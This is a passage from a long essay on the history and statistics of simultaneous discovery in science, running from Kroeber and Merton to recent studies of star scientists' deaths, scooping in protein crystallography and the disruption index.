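Kroeber didn't name any of these people, and his own dates weaken his argument. Without Darwin, the idea of natural selection would have come twenty years later, although the public would have heard of it at about the same time. Newton's calculus follows the same pattern. Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner, had also published the principle in 1831, in an appendix to a book about timber for ships, where almost nobody noticed it. His publication supports Kroeber's claim that the idea didn't need Darwin, but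 undermines the claim that it arrived only when the world was ready.

Kroeber made even bolder claims about Mendel's laws. He said biologists discovered them in 1900 because they could not have discovered them at any other time. Mendel's own earlier paper refutes this, unless a discovery counts only when other people take it up. Kroeber was also certain that without the three rediscoverers, six other people would have announced the laws within a year. This is a guess, and doubts about whether the rediscoverers worked independently weaken it.

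Edward Sapir was one of two anthropologists who replied to Kroeber in the same year. In *Do We Need a "Superorganic"?* (1917), he pointed out that Kroeber took his examples from science and invention, where individuals are easiest to replace. Discoveries in those fields look inevitable largely because the objective world is fixed, which leads the people who study it to the same results. Religion and art have no such constraint, and Sapir thought that Muhammad and Beethoven had changed them in ways that nobody else would have. His point also fills a gap in James's argument. Scientists' guesses may vary at random, but if nearly all of them conflict with the facts, the rest will tend to be alike.

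In the other reply, Alexander Goldenweiser argued that innovators inevitably put something of their own character into what they add to a culture, according to *responses to the superorganic* (2013), a summary on the anthropology blog Savage Minds. One example from the sciences is the notation that mathematicians took from Leibniz. Goldenweiser also suspected that anthropologists underrated individuals because they had few detailed accounts of individual lives in the societies they studied.

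### The list of 148

Kroeber had mentioned a dozen or so parallel inventions. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 in an article called *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, and Ogburn (1922), in *Social Change*, reprinted it in the same year. They had collected the cases from histories of science and of practical inventions, mostly covering the last few centuries. Three of the entries read:

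- "Discovery of oxygen. By Scheele (1774), and Priestley (1774)."
- "Law of inverse squares. By Newton (1666), and Halley (1684)."
- "Principle of hydrostatics. By Archimedes, and Stevinus (1608)."

The oxygen entry is the kind of case that supports the argument. Newton and Edmond Halley arrived at the rule that gravity weakens with the square of distance eighteen years apart, a substantial delay. The hydrostatics entry should not be on the list, because Simon Stevin came more than 1,800 years after Archimedes and had studied him. The law of inertia is a doubtful entry because Newton, the last of the three men listed for it, credited Galileo, the first.

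Ogburn acknowledged such difficulties, warning that one person's contribution was often more complete than another's and that it was sometimes hard to say where one discovery ended and the next began. He left out the circulation of the blood because Andrea Cesalpino's work in 1571 differed too much from William Harvey's in 1616. Strictly removing the bad entries would still leave dozens of good ones. In 1838, for example, three astronomers made the first measurements of the distance to a star, each using a different star.

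The list was part of a larger argument about why people invent more in some periods than in others. Invention needs both able people and a stock of existing knowledge and tools. Nobody could have invented the streetcar in the last ice age, however clever they were. Need is not enough either. Ogburn pointed out that earlier societies needed ways to keep babies alive more urgently than ours does, but did not find them. The sociologist Ernest Burgess had already drawn a similar distinction in *The Function of Socialization in Social Evolution* (1916). He thought that inborn differences help decide who invents, and that people's part in the mental life of their group helps or hinders their inventing.

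Inventors come from the upper part of the distribution of ability, but Ogburn saw no evidence that this distribution had shifted much since the last ice age. The stock of culture had meanwhile grown enormously. So if one century produces many more inventions than another, the growth of the stock must be the reason. He expected the stock to grow roughly like compound interest, because people with more materials and techniques can combine them in more ways.

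Some inventions look like simple combinations of existing parts. In a passage from their 1922 article, quoted in Kelly (2010), Ogburn and Thomas noted that at least six men claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway, and asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" It probably is, but the example is little evidence that discoveries are inevitable when their parts fit together less obviously.

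### Constant or unimportant

The social psychologist Floyd Allport, in *Social Change*, a 1924 review of Ogburn's book, objected that someone must still have the capacity to conceive an invention, even if several people conceive it at once. He called it bad logic to ignore a cause because it is stable. A small calculation shows why he was right. Suppose that the number of inventions per year is proportional both to the number of able people, A, and to the stock of culture, C:

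inventions per year = k × A × C

Here k is a constant. If A stays at 1,000 for two centuries while the stock, C, grows twentyfold, the number of inventions also grows twentyfold, and C accounts for all of the growth. But if half of the able people had been missing at the end of that time, there would have been only half as many inventions. Ability is therefore indispensable to invention even though it contributes nothing to the growth. Ogburn's argument shows at most that ability was constant.

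Ogburn's argument may not support his conclusion about culture, because it leaves out population growth, which is separate from both culture and the distribution of ability. That distribution can stay the same while the number of able people grows, and the world's population rose from roughly 600 million in 1700 to 1.6 billion in 1900. Sapir made a similar point in 1917, when he wrote that larger societies are more likely to contain remarkable people. Schooling also spread between 1700 and 1900, which let more people use their ability. Ogburn recognized that training raises ability but counted this as an effect of culture, so the spread of schooling fits his conclusion if "culture" includes education.

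Allport's other arguments were weaker. He denied that ability was constant, partly by citing supposed inborn differences in intelligence between races, for which the tests of his day gave no sound evidence. He also predicted that engineers, chemists and mechanics from New York, sent empty-handed to a part of Australia without industry, would build a creditable civilization in a few years. But they would have carried much of New York's stock of culture in their heads, so the example supports Ogburn at least as well as it supports Allport.

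Neither man's argument shows whether particular people were replaceable. That depends on how evenly the 1,000 able people share the work, and the distribution of ability could be constant whether ten of them do most of it or all do the same amount. The list of 148 is better evidence, because each sound entry shows that at least two people could make the discovery. But the discoverers were often remarkable people, with Galileo appearing in seven entries and Newton in five.

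Allport also complained that Ogburn had not listed the inventions made only once. Without such a list, nobody could say whether 148 multiples were half of all important discoveries or one in a hundred. Ogburn had already dismissed the idea of a list, because an invention that became widely known after being made once never had the chance to become a multiple. But for the same reason, nobody can assume that it would have become one if the first discoverer had stayed silent.

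Discoveries that spread slowly, as the spherical Earth did, are a better test. Ogburn himself raised the hardest case, the wheel. He thought people had probably invented it only once, although many societies had rolling logs and some had animals to pull a load. He answered that a fuller account of the conditions would explain why. That is hard to refute, because a historian can always find something missing from a place where an invention didn't happen. James had made the same complaint about Grant Allen's explanations of national character.

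In this case, though, later evidence supported Ogburn. In 1946 the archaeologist Gordon Ekholm drew attention to small clay animals on wheels that people in Mexico had made before contact with Europe. These people had evidently thought of the wheel but had no large animals to pull a cart.

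## Merton's hypothesis and the arithmetic of multiples, 1961 to 1990

In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, Merton (1961) proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that look like singletons. This gave a reason to distrust the list of one-time inventions that Allport had wanted from Ogburn. Merton thought independent rediscovery was normal, though other writers had treated it as strange, and that a discovery with a single discoverer needed the special explanation. He suspected that other people had usually been working toward the same discovery and stopped when they heard it had been made.

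### Work that left no trace

Some of Merton's evidence comes from discoveries that scientists didn't publish. Ohm's law, which relates electric current to voltage, is named after Georg Ohm because he published it in 1827, and for fifty years it looked like one man's discovery. In 1879 James Clerk Maxwell edited the electrical papers of Cavendish, who had died in 1810, and these showed that Cavendish had found much the same relation by comparing the strength of the shocks he gave himself. Carl Friedrich Gauss also left much of his work on elliptic functions unpublished, and Niels Abel and Carl Jacobi rediscovered it independently in the 1820s. Historians can uncover such cases only when the papers survive and somebody thinks them worth reading, so there are probably others that nobody will find.

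Merton also collected reports from scientists who gave up a project because someone else had published first. He traced one near miss, Sigmund Freud's, in detail. In 1884 Freud was experimenting with cocaine and guessed that it might be useful for the eye. He wrote to his fiancée that any number of other people might already be working on it, then broke off to visit her. By the time he returned, his friend Carl Koller had done the decisive experiment, and Koller became known as the discoverer of local anaesthesia. We know how close Freud came only because he kept writing about it for the next forty years. But he had talked to Koller about cocaine beforehand, so the two were not independent, and the same may be true of many other near misses.

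The third kind of evidence is the way scientists behave. They rush into print, keep early results secret and have even deposited sealed, dated notes with academies. Newton's anagram of 1676 served the same purpose as these notes. Merton cited a survey of leading American scientists in which rivalry was the most common motive after curiosity. He later found the same race for priority in Watson's memoir of the work on DNA (*Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, 1968). Merton reasoned that scientists who expect to be beaten to a discovery must know that others are close to it. The historian Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments.

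The rush to publish is weaker evidence than the other two kinds, because it shows what scientists believe about their rivals, not how close those rivals are. Someone who stands to lose all the credit by coming second has reason to hurry even if a rival is unlikely. Scientists also hurry much less when they have a field to themselves. Freud recalled that in his early years, when hardly anyone else was working on his subject, he could put off publication for as long as he pleased. Newton and Darwin each waited about twenty years or more to publish. This pattern suggests that multiples are common in crowded fields and that some discoverers elsewhere were alone.

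### Kelvin and thirty other scientists

Merton's main example of a genius who did the work of many other scientists was the physicist William Thomson, Lord Kelvin. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber read about 400 of Kelvin's 661 papers and addresses. In them, Kelvin acknowledged that other people had also made at least 32 of his independent discoveries. These 32 multiples involved 30 other scientists. Some, such as Hermann von Helmholtz and George Stokes, were among the best physicists of the century, and others were merely competent.

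None of the 32 discoveries depended on Kelvin, since somebody else also made each of them, but it took thirty people to match what he did alone. Malcolm Gladwell later popularised this idea in a New Yorker article, and Basulto (2008) quotes him as calling the genius "merely an efficient source of insight".

In the waiting-time model, a replaceable person can still matter a great deal. Suppose that Kelvin held a third of the total rate of discovery on each of 32 problems, and that each had an expected wait of ten years. Without him, each wait would lengthen to 15 years, adding 160 years of delay across the 32 problems. A researcher with the same share of a single problem would account for only five years of delay. These figures are invented, but in the model a person's importance depends on both the number of problems they work on and their share of each.

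Merton's count doesn't measure what science would have lost without Kelvin, though. The thirty other scientists had already made these discoveries, so in some cases his absence would have made no difference. The largest loss would probably have been among his discoveries that nobody else made, which the count leaves out.

### How many people a problem needs

Merton was more careful about inevitability than Kroeber had been. A multiple proves that if one of its discoverers had failed, another would have succeeded. But Merton pointed out that historians usually know only who solved a problem, not how many others tried and failed. So nobody could say how many researchers are needed, or how able they must be, to make a solution likely within a given time.

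This mattered for research funding. Governments were spending much more on science by then, and officials in both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to avoid "wasteful duplication". Merton thought that duplication was wasteful on routine problems but often essential on hard ones. Suppose that each research group has a 20% chance of solving a problem within ten years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n groups succeeds is then:

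1 − 0.8ⁿ

If each group independently has a 20% chance of making a discovery, the chance that at least one of ten groups makes it is 89%. If a funder who dislikes duplication pays for only one group, the chance falls to 20%, and a discovery that had looked almost inevitable probably doesn't happen. Funding twenty groups instead of ten raises the chance only to 99%. Merton wanted to find the point at which another group adds too little to be worth paying for, but admitted that he had barely formulated the problem.

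Merton also thought duplication was useful because it made scientists less likely to overlook a discovery, as with the three reports of Mendel's laws in 1900.

Garfield (2004), in *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton*, recalls that one stated goal of the Science Citation Index, his catalogue of which papers cite which, was to prevent or identify unwitting repetition. If such tools work, they make multiples rarer, so a fall in multiples would not mean that individual scientists had become harder to replace.

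### A thousand apples

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price asked how many multiples we should expect from chance alone. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each grabbing an apple at random from a tree with 1,000 apples. The apples are possible discoveries and the people are scientists. Some apples will have several hands on them, and others will have none.

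The chance that any one person misses a particular apple is 999/1,000. The chance that all 1,000 people miss it is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.368. More generally, if each apple attracts an average of μ hands, the chance that exactly k hands land on it is close to:

P(k) = μᵏe^(−μ)/k!

This is the Poisson distribution, which describes how often an event happens when it has many independent chances to happen, each with a small probability. Here μ is 1, so about 368 apples have no hand on them, 368 have one, 184 have two, 61 have three and 19 have four or more. Of the 632 apples picked, 264 have more than one hand on them and 368, or 58%, are singletons.

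Price's model is a problem for Merton's claim that singletons need a special explanation. In the model, singletons are the most common kind of discovery, even though every apple is equally easy to reach and nobody is warned away from any of them. The model doesn't support the great-man account either, because the people who pick an apple alone are no better at picking than the rest.

### Merton's 264 cases

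Merton and Barber had examined 264 multiples in detail, the same number as in Price's model. The totals match only because Price chose 1,000 apples, so the test of the model is how the cases divide by number of discoverers. Of the 264 multiples, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, six had five, eight had six, and three had more than six. Price found these counts fairly similar to his model's.

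In a Poisson distribution, the ratio of triplets to doublets is μ/3. Merton counted 51 triplets and 179 doublets, which gives a μ of about 0.855. Each later count is the previous one multiplied by μ/k, where k is the number of discoverers, so there should be 51 × 0.855/4, or about 11, quadruplets. The last two columns below are new calculations, not Merton's or Price's.

| Number of discoverers | Merton's cases | Price's 1,000 apples | Poisson fitted to the first two counts | Two kinds of problem |
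|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 | 179 | 181 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 | 51 | 49 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 | 11 | 16 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 5 |
| 7 or more | 3 | 0.1 | Under 0.1 | 5 |

The simple Poisson distribution predicts about 13 discoveries with four or more discoverers, but Merton recorded 34. A higher mean doesn't solve this. A mean of about 1.4 best fits all the counts together, but it predicts 73 triplets instead of the observed 51, and still fewer than two sextuplets.

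The obvious explanation is that some problems attract many capable people at once and others attract almost nobody. The last column assumes that 97% of problems are ordinary, with an average of 0.7 discoverers, and 3% are popular, with an average of four. This mixture fits well, but that is not surprising with three adjustable numbers, and other mixtures would probably fit too. In this mixture, half of the ordinary problems go unsolved in the period, compared with 2% of the popular ones, so each account could be right about some discoveries. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), a much larger study based on citations, also found more discoveries with many discoverers than the Poisson distribution predicts.

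In about a fifth of the multiples Merton dated, the discoveries were made within a year of each other, but in about a third they were ten or more years apart. If the later discoverer worked independently, the earlier discovery had not reached them, so in many of these cases the first discoverer had probably helped other scientists as little as Mendel had before 1900.

### Simonton on inevitability

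The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton used these distributions to argue against the idea that discoveries are inevitable. The reasoning he opposed, as *The Psychologist* describes it, is that the electric lamp must have been due in 1879, whoever got the credit, because Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented one that year. But two successes don't show that success was likely. If enough people buy lottery tickets, two of them will sometimes win in the same week, even though each had little chance of winning.

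Suppose instead that discoveries were close to inevitable, with ten people working on each one and each having a 50% chance of success. Only one problem in 1,000 would go unsolved, and about 1% would have a single discoverer. The most common result would be five discoverers, in about a quarter of cases. Real lists have far more doublets than anything else, which is what we would expect if many people try and each is unlikely to succeed.

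In 1979 Simonton published a larger list of 579 multiples. It had 449 doublets, 104 triplets, 18 quadruplets, seven quintuplets and one sextuplet. Applied to these counts, the method used for Merton's list gives a mean of about 0.7 and predicts 18 quadruplets, between two and three quintuplets and 0.3 sextuplets. Simonton's list is much closer to a simple Poisson distribution than Merton's, so some of the excess in Merton's list may come from how he and Barber chose their cases. With a mean of 0.7, half of all possible discoveries would go unmade in the period. Simonton concluded that chance explained the pattern better than genius or the spirit of the age. But he found that eminent scientists took part in more multiples, as one would expect from Merton's account of Kelvin.

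The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected in 1983 that the model ignores communication. Once scientists hear of a discovery, they stop trying to make it, so each discovery makes a repeat less likely. This must be true to some extent, but it would make large multiples rarer, and Merton's list already has more of them than the simple model predicts.

Simonton responded to such complications in 1986 with six computer simulations. Among other things, he let scientists hear about one another's successes and failures, let the supply of discoveries run out, and made some discoveries easier than others. The simulations all produced the same distribution of doublets, triplets and larger multiples, but different numbers of "nulltons", his term for discoveries that nobody made.

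That disagreement undermines his case against inevitability. Suppose Price's pickers return for the 368 apples they missed, with one picker for each remaining apple in every new round. About 135 apples survive the second round, 50 the third and 18 the fourth. By then the pickers have taken 98% of the crop, but in every round 58% of the apples picked had only one picker reaching for them. The distribution of multiples would look the same after four rounds as after one, so we can't use it to determine whether the missed discoveries are lost or only delayed.

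This version of the model also implies that if the only person holding an apple had stayed at home, someone else would have picked it 1.6 rounds later on average. A round is the time it takes for news of a discovery to end the search for it. If a round lasts one year, the delay is about 19 months, but if it lasts ten years, the delay is 16 years.

### Whether the cases are the same discovery

All these calculations depend on being able to tell when two people have found the same thing. In a 1959 essay, Kuhn doubted that this was so for the twelve people who each grasped at least part of the idea of energy conservation between 1830 and 1850, because they had started from different places. Julius Robert Mayer, a ship's doctor, noticed in Java that his patients' venous blood was unusually red, and inferred that the body burns less food in a hot climate. James Joule measured how much paddles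 warmed the water they stirred. Helmholtz started from the impossibility of perpetual motion and worked out the mathematics.

Physics may not have needed all twelve, even if they didn't all make the same discovery. That depends on whether their contributions overlapped or were separate parts that only worked together. Mayer and Joule overlapped, because each calculated how much mechanical work is equivalent to a given amount of heat. Mayer's 1842 figure was only about 15% too low. Helmholtz's general mathematical treatment would have been harder to replace from their work. Counting all twelve as discoverers of one thing hides this difference.

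The economist Jacob Schmookler made a similar complaint about Ogburn and Thomas's list in 1966, arguing that many of its entries are broad categories of invention rather than single inventions. The historian Edward Constant used steam turbines as an example in 1978. Gustaf de Laval drove a single wheel with jets of steam at up to 30,000 revolutions a minute. Charles Parsons passed the steam through many rows of blades, so that each took a little of its energy and the machine could run more slowly. Of the two designs, only Parsons's could be scaled up for power stations and large ships. But in 1896 Charles Curtis patented another design that could also run large generators. Judging by the patent dates, power stations might have waited about twelve years for a suitable turbine without Parsons.

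In 1983 the economist Don Patinkin proposed a stricter test, under which two works count as the same discovery only if they have the same central message. A passing remark is not enough, even if it looks brilliant in hindsight. He applied this test to John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* of 1936, which other economists thought Michał Kalecki in Poland and a group in Stockholm had anticipated. For Patinkin, Keynes's central message was that output adjusts until saving equals investment, which can leave an economy stuck with high unemployment. He found that the Swedish economists were mainly concerned with prices and Kalecki with cycles of investment, so he concluded that neither had anticipated Keynes.

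Patinkin's test makes sense for deciding who deserves credit, but it can exaggerate how much one person's absence would matter. Kalecki had published much of the necessary analysis in 1933. Even if he had not reached Keynes's conclusion, economists who read him might have reached it within a few years.

Nearly all discoveries or none can count as multiples, depending on how specifically they are described. Scerri (2015), in *The discovery of the periodic table as a case of simultaneous discovery*, counts at least six discoverers of the table within seven years and argues that simultaneous discovery is the rule. All six found that similar chemical properties recur when the elements are put in order. If the discovery must also include detailed and largely correct predictions of several unknown elements, Dmitri Mendeleev is almost the only discoverer. The looser description is better for judging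 whether Mendeleev was indispensable, because later chemists needed the table itself and would have found gallium, scandium and germanium without his predictions, though perhaps not as soon.

### What the lists leave out

Lists of multiples are drawn from histories of science, which favour famous discoveries. Famous discoveries probably attracted more competitors than ordinary ones did. Priority disputes also leave letters and pamphlets for historians to find. For both reasons, the lists probably make multiples look more typical of science than they are.

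Other biases work in the opposite direction. In his 1968 article *The Matthew Effect in Science*, based partly on interviews with Nobel laureates, Merton reported that when a famous scientist and an unknown one make the same discovery, the famous one usually gets most of the credit. One physicist said that this had annoyed him when he was young and that he now probably got credit for other people's ideas. If historians overlook the unknown scientist altogether, a multiple becomes a singleton, and the famous scientist looks harder to replace than they were.

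Discoverers who leave no record can substantially change these calculations. Suppose that an average of 3.4 people would independently solve each problem, but only a quarter of them leave a record, because the rest give up when they hear that someone else has solved it or never publish. If each person's chance of leaving a record is independent of the others', the recorded numbers still follow a Poisson distribution, with a mean of 3.4 × 0.25, or 0.85, which is the mean implied by Merton's doublets and triplets. But in this case only about 3% of problems would go unsolved, and 92% of the apparent singletons would have had at least one other discoverer who left no record.

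If historians have instead found everyone, the same mean implies that 43% of problems went unsolved and that the singletons really had only one discoverer. Merton's hypothesis is nearly right in the first case and badly wrong in the second, though the counts in the lists would be the same in both. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to count the people who were close to a discovery and never published it.

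## What data show about leading scientists and simultaneous work, 1972 to 2025

Databases of papers and careers are a better test of how much leading scientists matter than the historians' lists, because they cover ordinary scientists and little-read work as well as famous discoveries. They show very clearly that scientists are unequal, but give much less clear evidence on whether the leading ones are hard to replace.

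### Why a few scientists publish so much

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of several thousand chemists and physicists. He found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there were about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. Under this rule, about 60% of authors publish just once. If nobody publishes more than 100 papers, the 6% of authors with ten or more write about 45% of all papers.

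William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, suggested in 1957 how such large gaps could come from modest differences in ability. He listed eight things a scientist must do to publish a paper, including finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write it up, and putting up with the journal's corrections. If a scientist's output is the product of their abilities at these eight tasks, someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each will publish about 26 times as much (1.5⁸). Someone who is 10% better at each will publish about twice as much.

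In Shockley's model, a team could also replace a star whom no single colleague could match. Suppose two researchers are each 50% better than average at four of the eight steps, and their strengths don't overlap. Working alone, each publishes about five times as much as an average colleague. If each takes the steps they are good at, together they match the person who publishes 26 times as much. This assumes they can hand work to each other without losing anything, which is doubtful for steps as closely connected as finding a problem and recognising a result.

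In 1972 the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested the idea that the best science depends on a large amount of minor work. They called it the Ortega hypothesis, after the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who had written that mediocre people were largely responsible for the progress of experimental science. The Coles looked at whose work university physicists cited in their best papers. The cited authors were mostly eminent and heavily cited, so the Coles suggested that science might progress just as fast with far fewer scientists.

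Citations are a poor guide to what a physicist relied on, since few people cite the makers of their instruments or the textbooks they learned from. But even a perfect record of influence would not support the Coles' suggestion, because it would leave out people who tried to make the same discovery and failed. In the waiting-time model with 100 equal researchers, the one who makes the discovery gets all the citations because the others produce nothing to cite. Without the other 99, though, the expected wait would have been 1,000 years instead of ten.

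Roberta Sinatra and her co-authors tried to separate luck from lasting differences between scientists in 2016. They studied the careers of 2,887 physicists and found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other paper they wrote. In their model, the number of citations a paper receives within ten years is:

citations = Q × p

Here p is luck, which varies from paper to paper and has the same distribution for every scientist. Q differs between scientists but stays constant throughout each one's career. For equally lucky papers, a scientist with a Q of 2 gets twice as many citations as one with a Q of 1. Q helped predict who would win prizes, but luck varied more between papers than Q did between scientists.

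Q may reflect talent, but it also includes anything else that stays roughly constant over a career and attracts citations, such as a famous name, a popular subject or a rich laboratory. The model therefore shows that some scientists consistently do better than others, but not why.

### Why output does not measure delay

Suppose two chemists work on the same 50 problems and one always finishes a week before the other. If only the first to finish can publish, she has 50 discoveries and the other chemist has none. She would be a star by any measure of output, but without her each discovery would have come just one week later.

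Another scientist might publish only one paper in her life, on a problem that nobody else would have solved for thirty years. Lotka's counts would place her among the 60% of authors with a single paper. Unequal output is therefore compatible with either account of discovery. Better evidence comes from cases in which a productive scientist suddenly disappears from a field.

### When a leading scientist dies

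In *Superstar Extinction* (working paper 2008, journal version 2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 leading American life scientists who died suddenly while active in research. Sudden deaths are useful because they are unlikely to be related to how well the scientists' colleagues were doing. The economists followed 5,267 of the dead scientists' coauthors and compared them with similar researchers whose eminent coauthors had not died. They gave more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

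The coauthors' output fell by about 8%, or about 5% excluding papers written with the star. The loss took three or four years to become clear, and the economists found no sign of a recovery. Since the average star had 47 coauthors, the total loss was roughly the output of two and a half to four average coauthors, in addition to the star's own work. The waiting-time model does not include this effect.

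Azoulay and colleagues found more evidence that coauthors suffered from losing a source of ideas than from losing a powerful friend. Coauthors whose subjects overlapped most with the star's suffered most, while those at the same institution did no worse than the rest. Whether the star had sat on the panels that award government grants also made little difference. This gives some support to the great-man account, because the coauthors evidently couldn't get what they had lost from anyone else.

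But the stars died at 57 on average, after publishing about 140 papers each. Their deaths show what science loses when a distinguished career ends early. That may be very different from what science would have lost if they had never become scientists. The economists admitted that they could think of "no experiment, natural or otherwise" that would also capture what a field gained while its star was alive. In *Lost voices*, the neuroscientist Marder (2015) points to another loss, the science that the dead person would have gone on to do. Coauthors' publication records can't show that loss.

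Coauthors' records also can't show whether strangers took over the star's subject. In 2019 Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied this in a larger group of 452 eminent life scientists, some of whom had died after a long illness. For each paper from a star's laboratory in the last five years of the star's life, they used software to find papers with similar words and subject headings, and treated each group as a small subfield. For example, a 1998 paper on yeast from Ira Herskowitz's laboratory had 72 related papers. They compared the 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 whose stars were still alive.

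| Who wrote the papers in the subfield | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| The star's former collaborators | −20.7% |
| Everyone else except the star | +8.6% |
| Both groups together | +5.2%, not clearly different from zero |

The total could rise because collaborators had been writing only about 11% of the papers. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no previous work in the subfield, rather than from the star's established rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions, but they used more recent ideas, often from other fields, and seldom cited the star. Their papers were disproportionately likely to be among the most cited in biomedicine.

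The stars do not seem to have deliberately excluded outsiders. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on a grant panel and only three edited a journal. But the growth was concentrated in the subfields of the most eminent stars, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been unwilling to compete with them. Judging by the number of papers, this deterrent mattered at least as much in these subfields as the harm to collaborators.

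That doesn't show that the stars were replaceable. The counts leave out the star's own papers before and after the death, so we don't know whether the newcomers made up for what the star would have published. The newcomers also published no more in total than before, which suggests that they gave up other work to enter the subfield. Growth in the subfield may therefore have slowed progress elsewhere. The newcomers also may not have made the discoveries that the star would have made, even if they published on the same subject.

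### Scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany

The Nazi government removed many more scientists at once, including younger ones. A law of April 1933 expelled Jewish and politically unwelcome officials from public service, including university staff. *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果* (Onozuka, 2012), a Japanese review of research on the dismissals, reports that German universities lost between 13% and 18% of their researchers within about a year. Some departments lost more than half and others lost nobody, so researchers could compare scientists who stayed in departments with heavy losses with those in departments that had none.

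In *Peer Effects in Science*, the economist Waldinger (2009) studied how losing colleagues affected the productivity of all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. The published version reports no sign that losing colleagues in the same department made the remaining scientists less productive, even when the colleagues were outstanding. But a working-paper version, *Peer effects in science* (2009), estimates that losing one coauthor of average quality reduced a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry.

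These losses are larger than the 5% to 8% among American life scientists, probably because a German physicist in 1933 had far fewer coauthors, so each mattered more. In both cases, scientists depended much more on the people they worked with, wherever those people were, than on other colleagues in their department. The exception was doctoral students, who had not yet found collaborators elsewhere. An early version of the study found that the quality of their department's professors was very important for them. Some of the harm from a leading scientist's absence may therefore appear a generation later, among people who would have been better scientists if they had trained with her.

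*Bombs, Brains, and Science*, a post on the Progress Forum, describes a later study in which Waldinger compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. In the short run, a department's output fell about four times as much when it lost 10% of its scientists as when it lost 10% of its buildings. Bombed departments recovered, but those that had lost scientists were still behind decades later. Losing star scientists did particular harm because departments had relied on them to attract other good scientists.

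These results concern departments in Germany, and science as a whole may have lost much less. Most of the dismissed scientists emigrated, and many continued their research in Britain or the United States. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger estimated in 2014 that patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the areas of chemistry where Jewish refugees from Germany had worked. Most of the increase came from people the refugees attracted to those areas.

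The arrival of the refugees drew newcomers into a field, and so did the deaths of stars in the American studies. These findings are compatible if a leader helps a field by bringing new ideas but later holds it back because her presence discourages others from trying theirs. That is only one possible explanation, and the studies differ in period, country and subject.

### Teams that came second

We can also look for people who were about to make the same discovery anyway. In 2020, Michaël Bikard published a method for finding what he called idea twins, papers by different teams that report the same discovery at about the same time. Later authors tend to cite these papers side by side in the same bracket, so a computer can search for such pairs.

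Bikard wanted the twins mainly to study what happens to the same idea in two different settings. In earlier work on discoveries made simultaneously by a university and a company, he found that inventors paid less attention to the university's version. As with Newton and Leibniz, two people can make the same discovery but differ in how effectively they get others to use it.

His method finds a pair only if both teams published and later authors credited both. It can't count the people Merton most wanted to count, those who gave up when they heard that someone else had finished.

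Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a field in which some scientists who are beaten to a result still leave a record of their work. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and usually deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before they publish it. The archive records the date of the deposit and keeps the structure confidential until its release. A second team that deposits much the same structure before the first team's release date can't have copied it from the archive. The second team's deposit stays in the archive even if the team never publishes a paper.

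Hill and Stein's 2025 paper, *Scooped!*, measured what these teams lost by coming second. They were about 2.5% less likely to publish their work and 18% less likely to get it into one of the ten leading journals. Their papers received about 20% fewer citations than the winners'. The effects on their careers were modest. Structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed expected much larger penalties, so scientists' hurry to publish is an unreliable guide to how much they stand to lose.

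Almost all the losing teams that were nearly finished still published, so for those teams the results count against Merton's idea that multiples disappear from view because the losers give up. But the data don't include teams that dropped their projects before they had a structure to deposit, and there could be many more of those.

Protein structures also fit the parallel-discovery account unusually well. The protein already exists and other biologists already want to know its shape, so nobody has to think of the question, and teams use similar methods to answer it. In a companion study, Hill and Stein found that the most promising proteins attracted the most competition and that teams determined their structures faster and less carefully. The absence of one team would usually delay a structure by a few months, and might even lead to better work. It would be risky to assume the same about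 information theory or general relativity, where finding the question was a large part of the achievement.

### Breakthroughs that displace the same paper

*Is Science Inevitable?*, by Linzhuo Li, Yiling Lin and Lingfei Wu, looks for multiples across all of science, using a database of more than 40 million journal articles. The authors rely on the disruption index, which compares how often later researchers cite a paper with how often they cite the older work it built on. For any paper, the index is:

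D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. Nⱼ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and Nₖ is the number that cite its references but not the paper. The index runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose 100 later papers cite an article, 80 of them without citing its references, and another 100 cite only the references. Then D is (80 − 20)/200, or 0.3. This equals 0.6 × 0.5, where 0.6 is the share of the article's citing papers that omit its references minus the share that include them, and 0.5 is the share of all 200 papers that cite the article. To score highly, a paper must be cited mostly without its references, and more papers must cite it than cite only those references.

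Li, Lin and Wu argue that a paper with a high score has replaced its most cited reference as the answer to the same problem. Their own examples give this mixed support:

| Paper | Its most cited reference | D |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and Crick on the structure of DNA, 1953 | Pauling and Corey's incorrect structure, 1953 | 0.88 |
| Nash on non-cooperative games, 1951 | Von Neumann and Morgenstern's book on game theory, 1944 | 0.28 |
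| Turing on computable numbers, 1937 | Gödel on undecidable statements, 1931 | 0.22 |
| Vaswani and others on the Transformer, 2017 | Hochreiter and Schmidhuber on long short-term memory, 1997 | 0.03 |

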